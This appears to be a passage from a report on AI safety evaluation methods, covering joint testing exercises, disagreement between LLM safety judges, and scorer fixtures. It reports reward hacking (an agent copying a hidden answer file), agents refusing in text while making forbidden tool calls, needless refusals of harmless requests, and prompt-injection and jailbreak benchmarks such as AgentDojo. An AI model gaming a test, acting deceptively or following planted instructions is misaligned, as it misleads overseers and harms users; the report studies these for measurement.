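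The human verdicts were not a fixed standard either. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they reread a reply, and few people were available to check one another's work in most languages. The participants also had to add a "not applicable" label for replies that fitted neither verdict.

Some verdicts depended on the country. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese replies in a Canadian context, and one prompt meant to test copyright infringement involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Britain protects works for 70 years after the author's death, and Eliot died in 1965, so a British annotator could reasonably reach the opposite verdict. A fixture for such a reply would have to specify the country.

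### Agents in the third exercise

In 2025, all ten members except the United States took part in an exercise on AI agents. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its team gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with the same simulated tools and simple scaffold. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that either led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction or were vague enough that a careless agent could send data to the wrong person.

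Two judges and a group of human annotators assessed each agent's actions. The following disagreement rates come from Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *International Joint Testing Exercise*, and the averages come from the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

| Judge | Lowest rate in any language | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 15% | 36% | about 23% |
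| Model D | 23% | 41% | about 28% |

These rates are higher than in the second exercise. Agents' actions are harder to assess than chat replies, and the models and tasks also differed. The procedure may also have contributed. After the second exercise, participants asked for the judge's verdicts to be left out of the main annotation sheets to avoid influencing the annotators. If some annotators in the second exercise had followed the judge when in doubt, that exercise understated the disagreement.

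The judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators, although both were stricter in Mandarin. For example, when an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, annotators failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. The annotators also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

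Some annotators chose "not applicable" more readily than others, which affected the published figures. Seah and colleagues define the pass rate as the number of passes divided by all tasks, but exclude "not applicable" tasks when they calculate disagreement with the judges. Suppose an annotator marks 70 of 156 tasks as passes, 60 as failures and 26 as not applicable. The pass rate is 45 per cent if all tasks are counted, as in their definition, and 54 per cent if the "not applicable" tasks are excluded. A fixture for the reporting rule could ensure that two institutes calculate the pass rate the same way, but they would still need to agree on when to use the label.

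A low pass rate also did not always mean that an agent was dangerous. On the vague tasks, an agent failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. The models averaged pass rates of about 46 and 23 per cent, and some of the failures were due to incompetence.

### Settings that made little difference

Britain led the other half of the exercise, which covered cybersecurity. The British, Australian and EU teams used Inspect to run two more models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. They began with a shared baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time.

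Most of the changes had little effect. Altering the agent's instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The pilot's first finding was that small differences in method can have a large impact, but the damaging differences there were in how a harness cut off and read answers. Here the teams shared an implementation and varied the conditions around it. The models also solved so few Cybench tasks that a worse setting could hardly lower their scores.

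The exception was temperature. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F was unaffected. (UK AISI's summary swaps the two models, but the statistics in the full report point to Model E.) The likely reason is that Model F could choose each token only from the 64 most probable, which limits the effect of a high temperature. The teams had not matched this setting, and Model E had no such limit. Two evaluators who both report "temperature 0.7" may therefore be sampling from their models differently.

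Repeated attempts at the same task often gave different results. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts and failed them in others. A task solved once in ten attempts counts as 0.1 of a success in an average success rate, but as a full success under a "solved at least once" rule. Evaluators with identical logs could therefore publish very different figures.

Both models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. These tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Running a reference solution first, as with the new version of SWE-bench Pro, would help find such faults.

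Joint testing has since moved beyond exercises. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of a new Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Readers of a joint assessment don't have to reconcile two reports, but they can judge how well the two institutes agree only if each also publishes its own results.

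### Written guidance in 2026

Three organisations have written advice based on experience of this kind. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and NIST asks readers which are established and which are only emerging.

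*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft and addresses independent evaluators in particular. It advises evaluators to always score outputs by the same criteria, but notes that they may need different prompts for different models to find the best each can do. The American and British SQuAD2.0 results would both be legitimate under this advice, provided each team stated its aim.

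The network limited the document to automated tests of what models can do, leaving out agents, tests of safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave. The document therefore doesn't cover tests of refusals, even automated ones such as the question about the neighbour's door. This leaves safety evaluators with the least shared guidance for much of their most important work.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) does cover agents and safeguards. It asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, comparing models or testing safeguards, and to choose a scaffold (which OpenAI, like Zhang and colleagues, calls a harness) that suits the claim. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI has an interest in how evaluators apply it. OpenAI suggests its own Codex as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different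 companies, and CAIS found that OpenAI's models do better in Codex than in a plain scaffold.

### Three recommendations as possible fixtures

A recommendation can produce consistent results only if two evaluators would carry it out the same way. The network's recommendation on dividing up a benchmark looks the most exact. The network advises evaluators to explore with two to five questions, use 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to improve their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. No question may appear in more than one group, which protects against evaluators tuning a prompt to the questions used for the final score.

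The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and lets evaluators decide which questions go in each group. Suppose two evaluators each set aside 50 questions from a benchmark of 200, and the model can answer 80 per cent of such questions. Each score would have a standard error of 5.7 points, and the difference between them a standard error of about 8, so a gap of up to 16 points would be consistent with chance. The evaluators could therefore disagree more by following the advice separately than by using all 200 questions. To avoid this, they would need a shared list that assigns every question to a group. A fixture could then check that a harness rejects a list with a duplicate and computes the score from the right group, but not whether someone had looked at the final questions early.

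The advice on judges is much less exact. The network tells evaluators to validate a judge against human verdicts on a "representative sample", but sets no sample size, measure of agreement or pass mark. One evaluator could accept Model C, which agreed with people about 77 per cent of the time in the third exercise, while another could require 95 per cent. Either could also raise the agreement rate by choosing a sample full of plain refusals. Fixtures would work well here once the evaluators had agreed on a set of replies, the verdicts and a pass mark. The network's members could start with the thousands of human-annotated replies they already have.

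OpenAI's advice on reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task, falls between these two. Its example is METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when it stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking. OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose which successes they disqualified and why.

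Two evaluators could both comply and still get different scores, because one may count disqualified runs as failures and the other may leave them out, as with crashes. A fixture can settle that once the evaluators choose a rule. Another fixture could contain a transcript in which the agent copies a hidden answer file, which nearly everyone would disqualify. A harder case is an agent that finds a helpful discussion of a similar problem online. The evaluators would have to decide whether to disqualify that run before they could write the fixture.

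### Questions without a consensus

The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on general principles, such as stating the purpose of an evaluation and making it repeatable. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists the questions they left open, including how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. A strict template could require every evaluator to state how many runs crashed and how it handled them in scoring, but a template written for multiple-choice questions would fit an agent test badly.

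They also left open how much to publish when a detailed method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. This matters for any shared suite because evaluators cannot check their scorers against unreleased transcripts. Nor did they settle whether every evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. Without one, evaluators may struggle to agree on the expected verdict for a borderline reply, because they have not said which harm they are judging it for.

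The members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but not on how to do it. The July document still leaves open what an evaluator with little money should do first and whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. A small non-profit and a government institute could therefore follow the same guidance and run quite different tests.

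## Safety benchmarks scored by one another's judges

The network's guidance lets each evaluator choose its own judge, and many published safety benchmarks come with one. In 2026, several research groups gave different judges the same replies, so any disagreement had to come from the scoring.

### From a transcript to a verdict

A judge needs an instruction, a transcript and a set of permitted answers. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) includes a short example. The judge must label each reply as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and the instruction defines each label in one sentence. The harness adds the user's request and the model's reply, and the judge returns only the label.

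The reply about door locks refuses and then explains, so it could count as either a refusal or unsafe compliance. The judge's instruction doesn't specify which label takes priority.

Other judges return a number, and the evaluator must choose a threshold for counting a reply as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate replies from 1 to 5. With a threshold of 3, 4.6 per cent of the replies counted as harmful. When they counted only replies with the maximum score, as some published studies do, the figure fell to 1.3 per cent.

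### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who call almost everything safe will agree most of the time even if they barely read the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as it actually does. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers often call values around 0.5 moderate and values above 0.6 substantial.

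Evaluators A and B, who scored 100 replies to questions like the one about the neighbour's door, would produce this table.

| | B: refusal | B: unsafe help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 75 | 20 | 95 |
| A: unsafe help | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The two scorers agree on 80 of the 100 replies. By chance they would both label 71.25 per cent of replies "refusal" (0.95 × 0.75) and 1.25 per cent "unsafe help" (0.05 × 0.25), so chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.725. Kappa is therefore 0.075 / 0.275, or 0.27, which is poor for two scorers that agree 80 per cent of the time.

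Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is when one label is very rare. If A flags one reply in 100 and B flags a different one, they agree on 98 replies but their kappa is slightly below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a test in which judges saw the same replies in six languages. One judge's answers on whether a reply was a refusal matched across languages 99.89 per cent of the time, but a measure related to kappa was 0.00 because there were almost no refusals. The paper therefore reports the raw agreement as well.

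### Five benchmarks and five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) paired the prompts from each of five safety benchmarks with the scorer from each benchmark, giving 25 combinations. All five benchmarks base their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to agree. Thirteen open models answered each benchmark's prompts once, and all five scorers rated the same replies.

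The prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, produced the following results.

| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Replies rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97.4% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | A reply that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance against policy | about 29% |
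| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also rated nearly all responses to the other benchmarks' prompts unsafe. Its rule is very broad, and it relies on a small model from 2023 that may apply the rule badly. The experiment cannot separate these possible causes, because each scorer combines a judge model, an instruction and a threshold. Even without this scorer, the highest rate is nearly four times the lowest.

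Across all the combinations, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The typical standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. The pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive.

The scorers agreed more about which models were safest. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest, and two models that had been altered to remove their refusals always ranked among the four least safe. Models in the middle changed rank the most. One model adapted for finance ranged over nine places, depending on the combination. An evaluator who only wants to identify a very unsafe model could probably use any of the four remaining scorers, but the choice of scorer matters when comparing two middling models.

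Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For fraud, different benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation was only 0.29 for privacy and 0.37 for political campaigning. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name, so some of the difference may come from differences in the questions. But when they read the most disputed cases, they also found disagreements of principle among the scorers, such as whether it is unsafe to discuss how someone might react to the secret collection of their travel history.

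### Twelve wordings of one instruction

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, April 2026) isolated the effect of the wording of the judge's instruction. Zhang wrote twelve versions of the instruction for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all defining harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Some versions told the judge to assess each claim separately, others to assess the whole reply, and some also told it that it was an experienced safety expert. The judge applied every version to six models' replies to 400 requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

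The share of DeepSeek V3's replies rated harmful varied from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, a range of 24.2 points, compared with only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1. Most of the variation came from phrasing. Zhang had meant three versions with the same structure and kind of introduction to be equivalent, but their results differed by up to 20.1 points.

The average kappa between pairs of versions was 0.62. It fell to 0.47 in a second experiment, in which Zhang divided the twelve versions among three judge models. The lower figure therefore combines the effects of wording and model.

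Copyright probably accounts for most of the swing. The harmful rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the benchmark, so a change of that size would shift the overall rate by about 10 points, compared with the actual average shift of about 12 across the six models. The judge was more consistent about chemical and biological requests, where the rate moved by 4.3 points, but the relative change was still large because the average harmful rate was only 5.5 per cent.

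*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports better agreement from a much larger sample. Three wordings of an instruction for a small Llama judge had an average kappa of 0.75 over nearly 2.5 million replies. Twelve versions naturally produce a wider range than three, and the two experiments used different labels. An evaluator can measure how much wording affects its own judge by rewording the instruction a few times and scoring the same replies with each version.

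### Which of two models looks safer

Differences between scorers matter most when they reverse a conclusion. Wan and colleagues tried the same jailbreak on two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and ran eight scorers on the 1,040 replies. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand. Two scorers disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

| Scorer | Llama-2 replies rated harmful | Llama-3 replies rated harmful |
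|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The human labels show little difference between the models, and the other six scorers put them within a point of each other. The HarmBench classifier's gap is also no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The reversal between these two scorers is therefore an exception among the eight, but a researcher who had used only one of the two would not have known that.

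The two scorers made different kinds of mistakes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 replies that the human annotator considered harmful, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Some of these misses may reflect a stricter definition of misinformation. In a similar case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which the classifier treated as parody and another scorer flagged for violence. People could reasonably argue for either verdict.

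OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the annotator did not count as harmful, and 32 of them contained refusal phrases. It scores a reply without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. These flags were errors, because no sensible definition of harm covers a plain refusal to help build a bomb.

All eight scorers gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies, or 89 per cent. They rejected 918 of these, which were mostly easy cases. The scorers disagreed on the other 112 replies, which included 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful.

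### Questions on which judges agree

Judges agree much more closely on needless refusals than on harmful compliance. In a May 2026 audit, Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models on four benchmarks with two judges, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. The judges' figures for how often each model refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, and their kappa was 0.847. For how often each model complied with harmful requests, the correlation was only 0.356. On ToxiGen, a hate-speech benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of needless refusal was 8.61 per cent under one judge and 8.71 per cent under the other, but its rates of harmful compliance were 0.11 and 1.12 per cent, a tenfold difference.

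Part of this contrast may be statistical. Rates of needless refusal on ToxiGen ranged from under 1 per cent to 50 per cent, so small disagreements hardly affect the order of the models. Rates of harmful compliance were below 1 per cent for all but three models, so a few disputed replies could change the order of most of them. But Al Hasan and Biswas found that the disputed replies were mostly mixed, with partial disclaimers or indirect help. Judges had trouble with the same kind of reply in the institutes' joint exercises.

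Scorers can also disagree about individual replies and still support the same general finding. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) compared three safety classifiers, models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Their pairwise kappas were 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47. One classifier flagged almost no replies about fraud, which its four policies don't specifically cover. All three still showed broadly the same trends when the researchers varied the documents they gave the models under test.

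More structured scoring brings judges closer to human verdicts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six scorers on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same judge model in the five that needed one. The best scorer, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3 per cent of replies in the first set and 95.2 per cent in the second. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal before it rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second on both sets. JADES's developers built the first set, which might have favoured their scorer, but a rival scorer's developers built the second.

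For *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a separate guideline for each of 200 harmful questions. Each guideline lists the few things a reply would have to contain to be useful to a malicious user, and the judge only checks which of them are present. This reduced the variance between three judge models by at least 76 per cent compared with other scoring methods. The judges agreed more because Huang and colleagues had already decided what counted as harm for each question.

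### A judge with published error rates

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, is unusually open about its judge's mistakes. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used 859 human-labelled replies to choose among candidate judges, each a combination of language models. The chosen judge passed 16.4 per cent of the hazardous replies as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones as hazardous. They had tuned it to miss few hazards, which tends to produce more false alarms.

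MLCommons advises against treating its judge's unsafe rates as precise but considers the judge stable enough for relative grading. It divides a system's unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference system, which is meant to cancel the part of the judge's error that affects every system alike. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair".

Such errors change the ratio between two systems' scores even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose 10 per cent of the reference system's replies are hazardous, and 20 per cent of another system's are. With the published error rates, the judge would flag about 42 and 47 per cent as hazardous. The order is still right, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.1, and the second system's grade rises from "Fair" to "Good".

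The real distortion must be smaller than this, because a judge that flags 37.9 per cent of safe replies would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9 per cent for any system. But the reported rates for the benchmark's eight systems averaged 11 per cent for ordinary prompts and 19 per cent under jailbreaks. The 859 labelled replies were presumably harder to judge than most, so nobody knows the judge's error rates on the replies it actually graded. Maple and colleagues also warn that the errors may differ between systems, and relative grading cannot correct for such differences.

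The human labels have limits too. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 replies and agreed well on the final verdict (reliability 0.88), but a single reviewer labelled the rest. The judge is therefore reasonable for ranking systems approximately, but a government couldn't use it to determine whether a system stays below a fixed limit of, say, 5 per cent.

### Agreed labels for disputed harms

Evaluators who want a shared suite have to distinguish a scorer's errors from its definition of harm. A scorer that flags plain refusals as harmful is faulty, and everyone can accept a fixture that exposes the fault. But if the suite's maintainers label the story about pirates harmful, they settle a dispute about values by convention, much as a fixture can settle whether a trailing comma is allowed.

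There is a good case for openly setting a convention on what counts as harmful, because someone already makes these decisions, usually without explaining them. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke harmful output, and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, 23 took one from earlier work, and 18 left it to the scoring model (some papers did more than one of these). A published convention gives critics something to object to and makes comparison possible. If a developer promises extra safeguards once a model's harmful rate passes some limit, the promise means little until people agree on what to count. Huang and colleagues show that judges can apply a detailed convention fairly consistently.

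The case for keeping several definitions is that people need safety scores for different purposes. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that information suitable for a trained intelligence officer may be unsuitable for a schoolchild. Laws also differ between countries, as the institutes found with *The Waste Land*. Some disagreements reflect real differences of opinion about what a model should do. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judges assess replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of them unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other judges were much more permissive. A single label would hide this disagreement from a bank that needs to know about it.

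Maintainers could try to avoid the problem by including only replies that everyone labels alike. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Do Encoders Suffice?* when they prepared training data for a new classifier. Their seven judges had a multi-rater kappa of only 0.23, which rose to 0.805 after the researchers removed the contested replies, 45 per cent of the total. This was a sensible way to get cleaner training data, but it did not make the judges any more consistent. Evaluators whose scorers all passed a suite of uncontested replies could still publish very different results, because real models also produce contested replies.

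It is better to keep those replies and mark them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, use a third label, "disputed", for 465 of their 37,660 records and exclude them from their rates of safe and unsafe replies. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) describes a similar warning for whole test scenarios, given when the average kappa among three judges falls below 0.6. One of its five scenarios got the warning.

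MLCommons's scoring standard can support several definitions at once. It gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much it helps someone carry it out. A separate document contains the rule that turns the scores into a verdict. For most categories, a 2 on either scale is a violation. The reply about door locks gives only general background, so it would probably score 0 for acceptance and 1 for help, and would pass. A stricter evaluator could keep the same scores and count any help at all as a violation.

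The drawback is that people agree less on the component scores than on the final verdict. MLCommons's nine reviewers had a reliability of 0.54 for acceptance and 0.63 for help, compared with 0.88 for the verdict. Different scores can lead to the same verdict, so applying the rule removes some disagreements. A stricter rule might bring them back, and maintainers would need to test each rule's reliability separately.

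Even so, a suite with a few named definitions would be more useful than one with a single compulsory definition. Its maintainers could choose one as the default for comparisons, particularly for harms such as fraud, where benchmarks already rank models alike. For privacy and political campaigning, evaluators should report results under at least two definitions. If A and B both did this for the replies about the neighbour's door, their figures would agree, and readers could see that the verdict on a fifth of the replies depends on the definition.

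## Recorded transcripts as fixtures for scorers

Evaluators who agree on a definition of harm can use evaluator fixtures to check whether their own scorers apply it. Several papers from 2026 describe something close to these fixtures, but most of the test cases are invented rather than recorded, and each group tested a single scorer or benchmark, not several competing ones.

### Fixtures for a sealed benchmark

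The software company Iterate.ai has built a benchmark of 128 office tasks, such as reading charts, combining spreadsheets and querying a database. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) explains how the scoring works, but the tasks are secret, so outsiders cannot see how the scorer treats a real reply. The company instead released invented fixtures that exercise the scoring rules.

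The scorer awards points for 987 separate checks across the benchmark. On tasks with a single spreadsheet, a reply earns 10 points for citing the right source, and the other 90 are divided equally among the answers. Suppose a task asks for three figures, worth 30 points each. A reply that cites the right cells and gets two figures right, but gives the third as 1,200 instead of −1,200, should score 70. A scorer that ignored minus signs would award 100, and a fixture containing this reply would expose the fault. Other fixtures could contain numbers just inside or just outside the permitted rounding error. On tasks that involve tools, 40 points depend on the agent's record of tool calls (its instructions to other software), so a useful fixture might contain the right calls in the wrong order.

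Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that their fixtures, which they wrote after the scored runs, prove little. Each fixture has three to five checks, while the real tasks have between five and sixteen, and the points do not follow the real weighting. A scorer could therefore pass every fixture and still weight the real tasks wrongly. They also list the secrecy of the tasks and their employer's commercial interest among the threats to the benchmark's validity.

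In one of their results, a system made up of two models from the Chinese company Z.AI scored 5 out of 100 on the tool tasks. The instructions required a reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with nothing around it. On 17 of the 18 tool tasks, the system wrapped valid JSON in ordinary prose, and the scorer rejected the reply. A more lenient scorer would have read most of these replies. A fixture containing such a reply would show that the two scorers differ, but not which one is right. Stenstrom and colleagues had published the strict rule beforehand, and concede that the strictness was their choice.

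### Thirteen tests of one function

Creadore and Woakz (2026), in *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, audited the evaluation code of Praxa, an AI agent application. They copied the function that computes Praxa's scores, confirmed that the copy was identical to the original, and ran it on 13 invented inputs without using a model. They replaced a dependency the function might have called with a dummy that would stop the test if called. The function never called it, so the tests ran the original scoring logic.

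The two researchers did not build the whole application or run the program that supplies the function with its inputs. They also used a different compiler version from the one the project specifies. The tests show that the function handles those 13 inputs correctly, but not that Praxa's past results were right. The researchers did not reproduce the runs behind those results.

The more serious problems they found concerned what the figures meant. One report on 139 cases listed 27 failures and also "zero gating failures". Both were correct, because the developers had exempted known gaps from the check that blocks a release. In another case, the database recorded 121 abandoned tool calls as lasting 2,147,483,647 milliseconds (about 25 days), the largest number the field could hold. The 99th percentile of call duration was 25 days with those calls included, and 38 seconds among completed calls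 that the server had observed. Correct arithmetic does not prevent this kind of error, so someone has to think of the abandoned call and write a fixture for it.

### A second scorer for 1,080 episodes

Researchers can also test a scorer by writing a second one and comparing the two on real recordings. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AGIBenchmark* after running 15 open models on 24 tasks, such as rebooking a disrupted train journey. Each task had several versions, which brought the total to 1,080 episodes. The main score depends on the final state of the simulated system, for example whether the agent really booked the ticket. The scoring also covers evidence, meaning whether the record supports the agent's account of its work.

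The second scorer reproduced the main result in all 1,080 episodes. The researchers corrected three of the evidence results after checking them against the task cards, which state each task's aims and rules. This difference is unsurprising, because judging how the agent reached its result takes more interpretation than checking whether a ticket is in the system.

Complete agreement on the main score is good evidence against simple programming faults, but weaker evidence that the scores are right. Two scorers based on the same task card will probably repeat any mistake in it. Even if the card is correct, they may share errors, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

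### When a run crashes

A scorer can handle every finished transcript correctly and still contribute to a misleading figure, because some runs never finish. Suppose two evaluators have the same 100 recorded runs, of which 70 succeed, 20 fail and 10 crash. One harness counts the crashes as failures, and the other drops them:

70 / (70 + 20 + 10) = 70 per cent

70 / (70 + 20) = 77.8 per cent.

The recordings don't show which figure is closer to the model's ability. If all ten crashed runs had finished, the success rate could have been anywhere from 70 to 80 per cent. Creadore and Woakz calculate upper and lower limits in this way for tool calls with missing durations, and an evaluator could publish similar limits beside the score.

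One fixture is enough to show the difference between the harnesses. For example, given a batch of three stored runs with one success, one failure and one crash, the first harness reports 33.3 per cent and the second 50 per cent. The two harnesses would report the same score on any fixture without a crashed run, so even a thousand of those would not reveal the difference.

This problem is widespread in current software. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 code repositories that researchers use to evaluate or train AI agents. None showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. The paper sorted the repositories by how they treat such runs, and counted one twice because it handles two kinds of test differently.

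| Treatment of failed runs | Entries |
|---|---|
| Absorbs serious failures into the score | 11 |
| Drops failures without a visible count | 31 |
| Logs failures somewhere, but not beside the score | 9 |

Masters and colleagues' closest match to the crashed-run example comes from SWE-bench. They conclude from the code that when the environment times out in the middle of a test, the official harness keeps the task in the total and counts it as unsolved. Two other programs leave the task out of the total, and a fourth may retry it and record a success.

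Harnesses also differ in how they handle judge output they cannot parse. FastChat, the software behind a well-known chatbot ranking, scores the reply −1 and then excludes it from the average. The testing tool promptfoo records a fail, and OpenAI's Evals library converts some unparseable verdicts to the lowest score available. A fixture containing one garbled verdict would distinguish the harness that drops it from the two that penalise the model.

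The audit is limited because Masters and colleagues chose the repositories deliberately rather than at random, and read the code instead of measuring how often runs fail. A rule for crashes hardly matters if only one run in 10,000 crashes. The repositories also vary in quality. Inspect, the British institute's platform, reports errors by default and fails to track them only if the user changes a setting.

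### Scoring the same recordings again

The same paper lists 37 discrepancies between reporting rules, including the MMLU case from 2023. Twenty-two concern success rates, nine concern costs or token counts, and six concern timing. In one case, two ways of counting stored text gave 260,421 and 130,213 tokens for the same request.

The list is more useful as a catalogue of things to check than as a measure of how much reporting rules matter. The researchers classify only five of its 37 entries as comparing the same output under two rules. Four of those concern tokens or costs, and the fifth compares work submitted by two scaffolds. Some of the other entries also change the prompt, and one compares how long two training programs took on identical hardware, which looks like a real difference in speed.

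The re-scoring experiment by Masters and colleagues is better evidence. They took stored outputs from public benchmarks and changed only the scoring method.

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Software that runs and checks the answers | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | Method of extracting the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Whether a missing solution counts as a failure | 2.3 |
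| BrowseComp (web research) | Grader | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Checking the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Definition of a pass | 20.9 |

The SWE-bench figure is a change in the gap between the scores of two scaffolds that used the same version of GPT-4o. One submitted nothing on 50 of 500 tasks, and the other submitted nothing on 4. Counting those tasks as failures gives a gap of 15.6 points, and leaving them out reduces it to 13.3.

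Scores change most when evaluators use a different criterion for success. On MLE-Bench, 34.2 per cent of the stored entries beat the median human competitor, and 13.3 per cent would have won a gold medal. Both figures are correct, and evaluators could remove the discrepancy by stating which one they mean.

The τ-bench case is harder. The choice of grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. An agent may make its tool calls in an unexpected order and still leave the database in the right state, and whether the order matters depends on the task. Most companies would call it a failure if an agent refunded a customer before checking the customer's identity, even if the refund turned out to be correct.

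Others can also use stored records to answer safety questions that the original researchers did not ask. Masters and colleagues reanalysed a public dataset from a benchmark called GAP, which labels an agent's text and tool calls separately. Of 4,855 samples with safe text, 1,002, or about 21 per cent, also contained a forbidden tool call. In 997 of those, the agent refused the request in writing. A scorer that reads only the final message would pass all of them, so such transcripts would be among the most valuable fixtures in an agent evaluator's set.

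### Recordings that nobody kept

Evaluators can make such fixtures only from saved transcripts. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, tried to reconstruct past results for 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the Inspect platform. For 110 of them, the necessary material was not available in a usable form. Some lacked the results that the original comparison relied on, and others lacked the judge's individual verdicts. The code was usually available, so anyone could rerun the test, but a new run produces new transcripts and cannot show how the old ones were scored.

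The remaining 14 included AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The following attack success rates come from the same stored runs.

| Rule | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Counting all runs | 1.1% | 14.1% | 27.2% |
| Conditional on the agent's usefulness | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |

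Claude is the safest of the three under every rule, but Gemini and GPT-4o mini swap places under the last one. Qin and Tong consider that rule disputable and keep it out of their main analysis. Because the records still exist, readers can see that the dispute affects only which model comes second.

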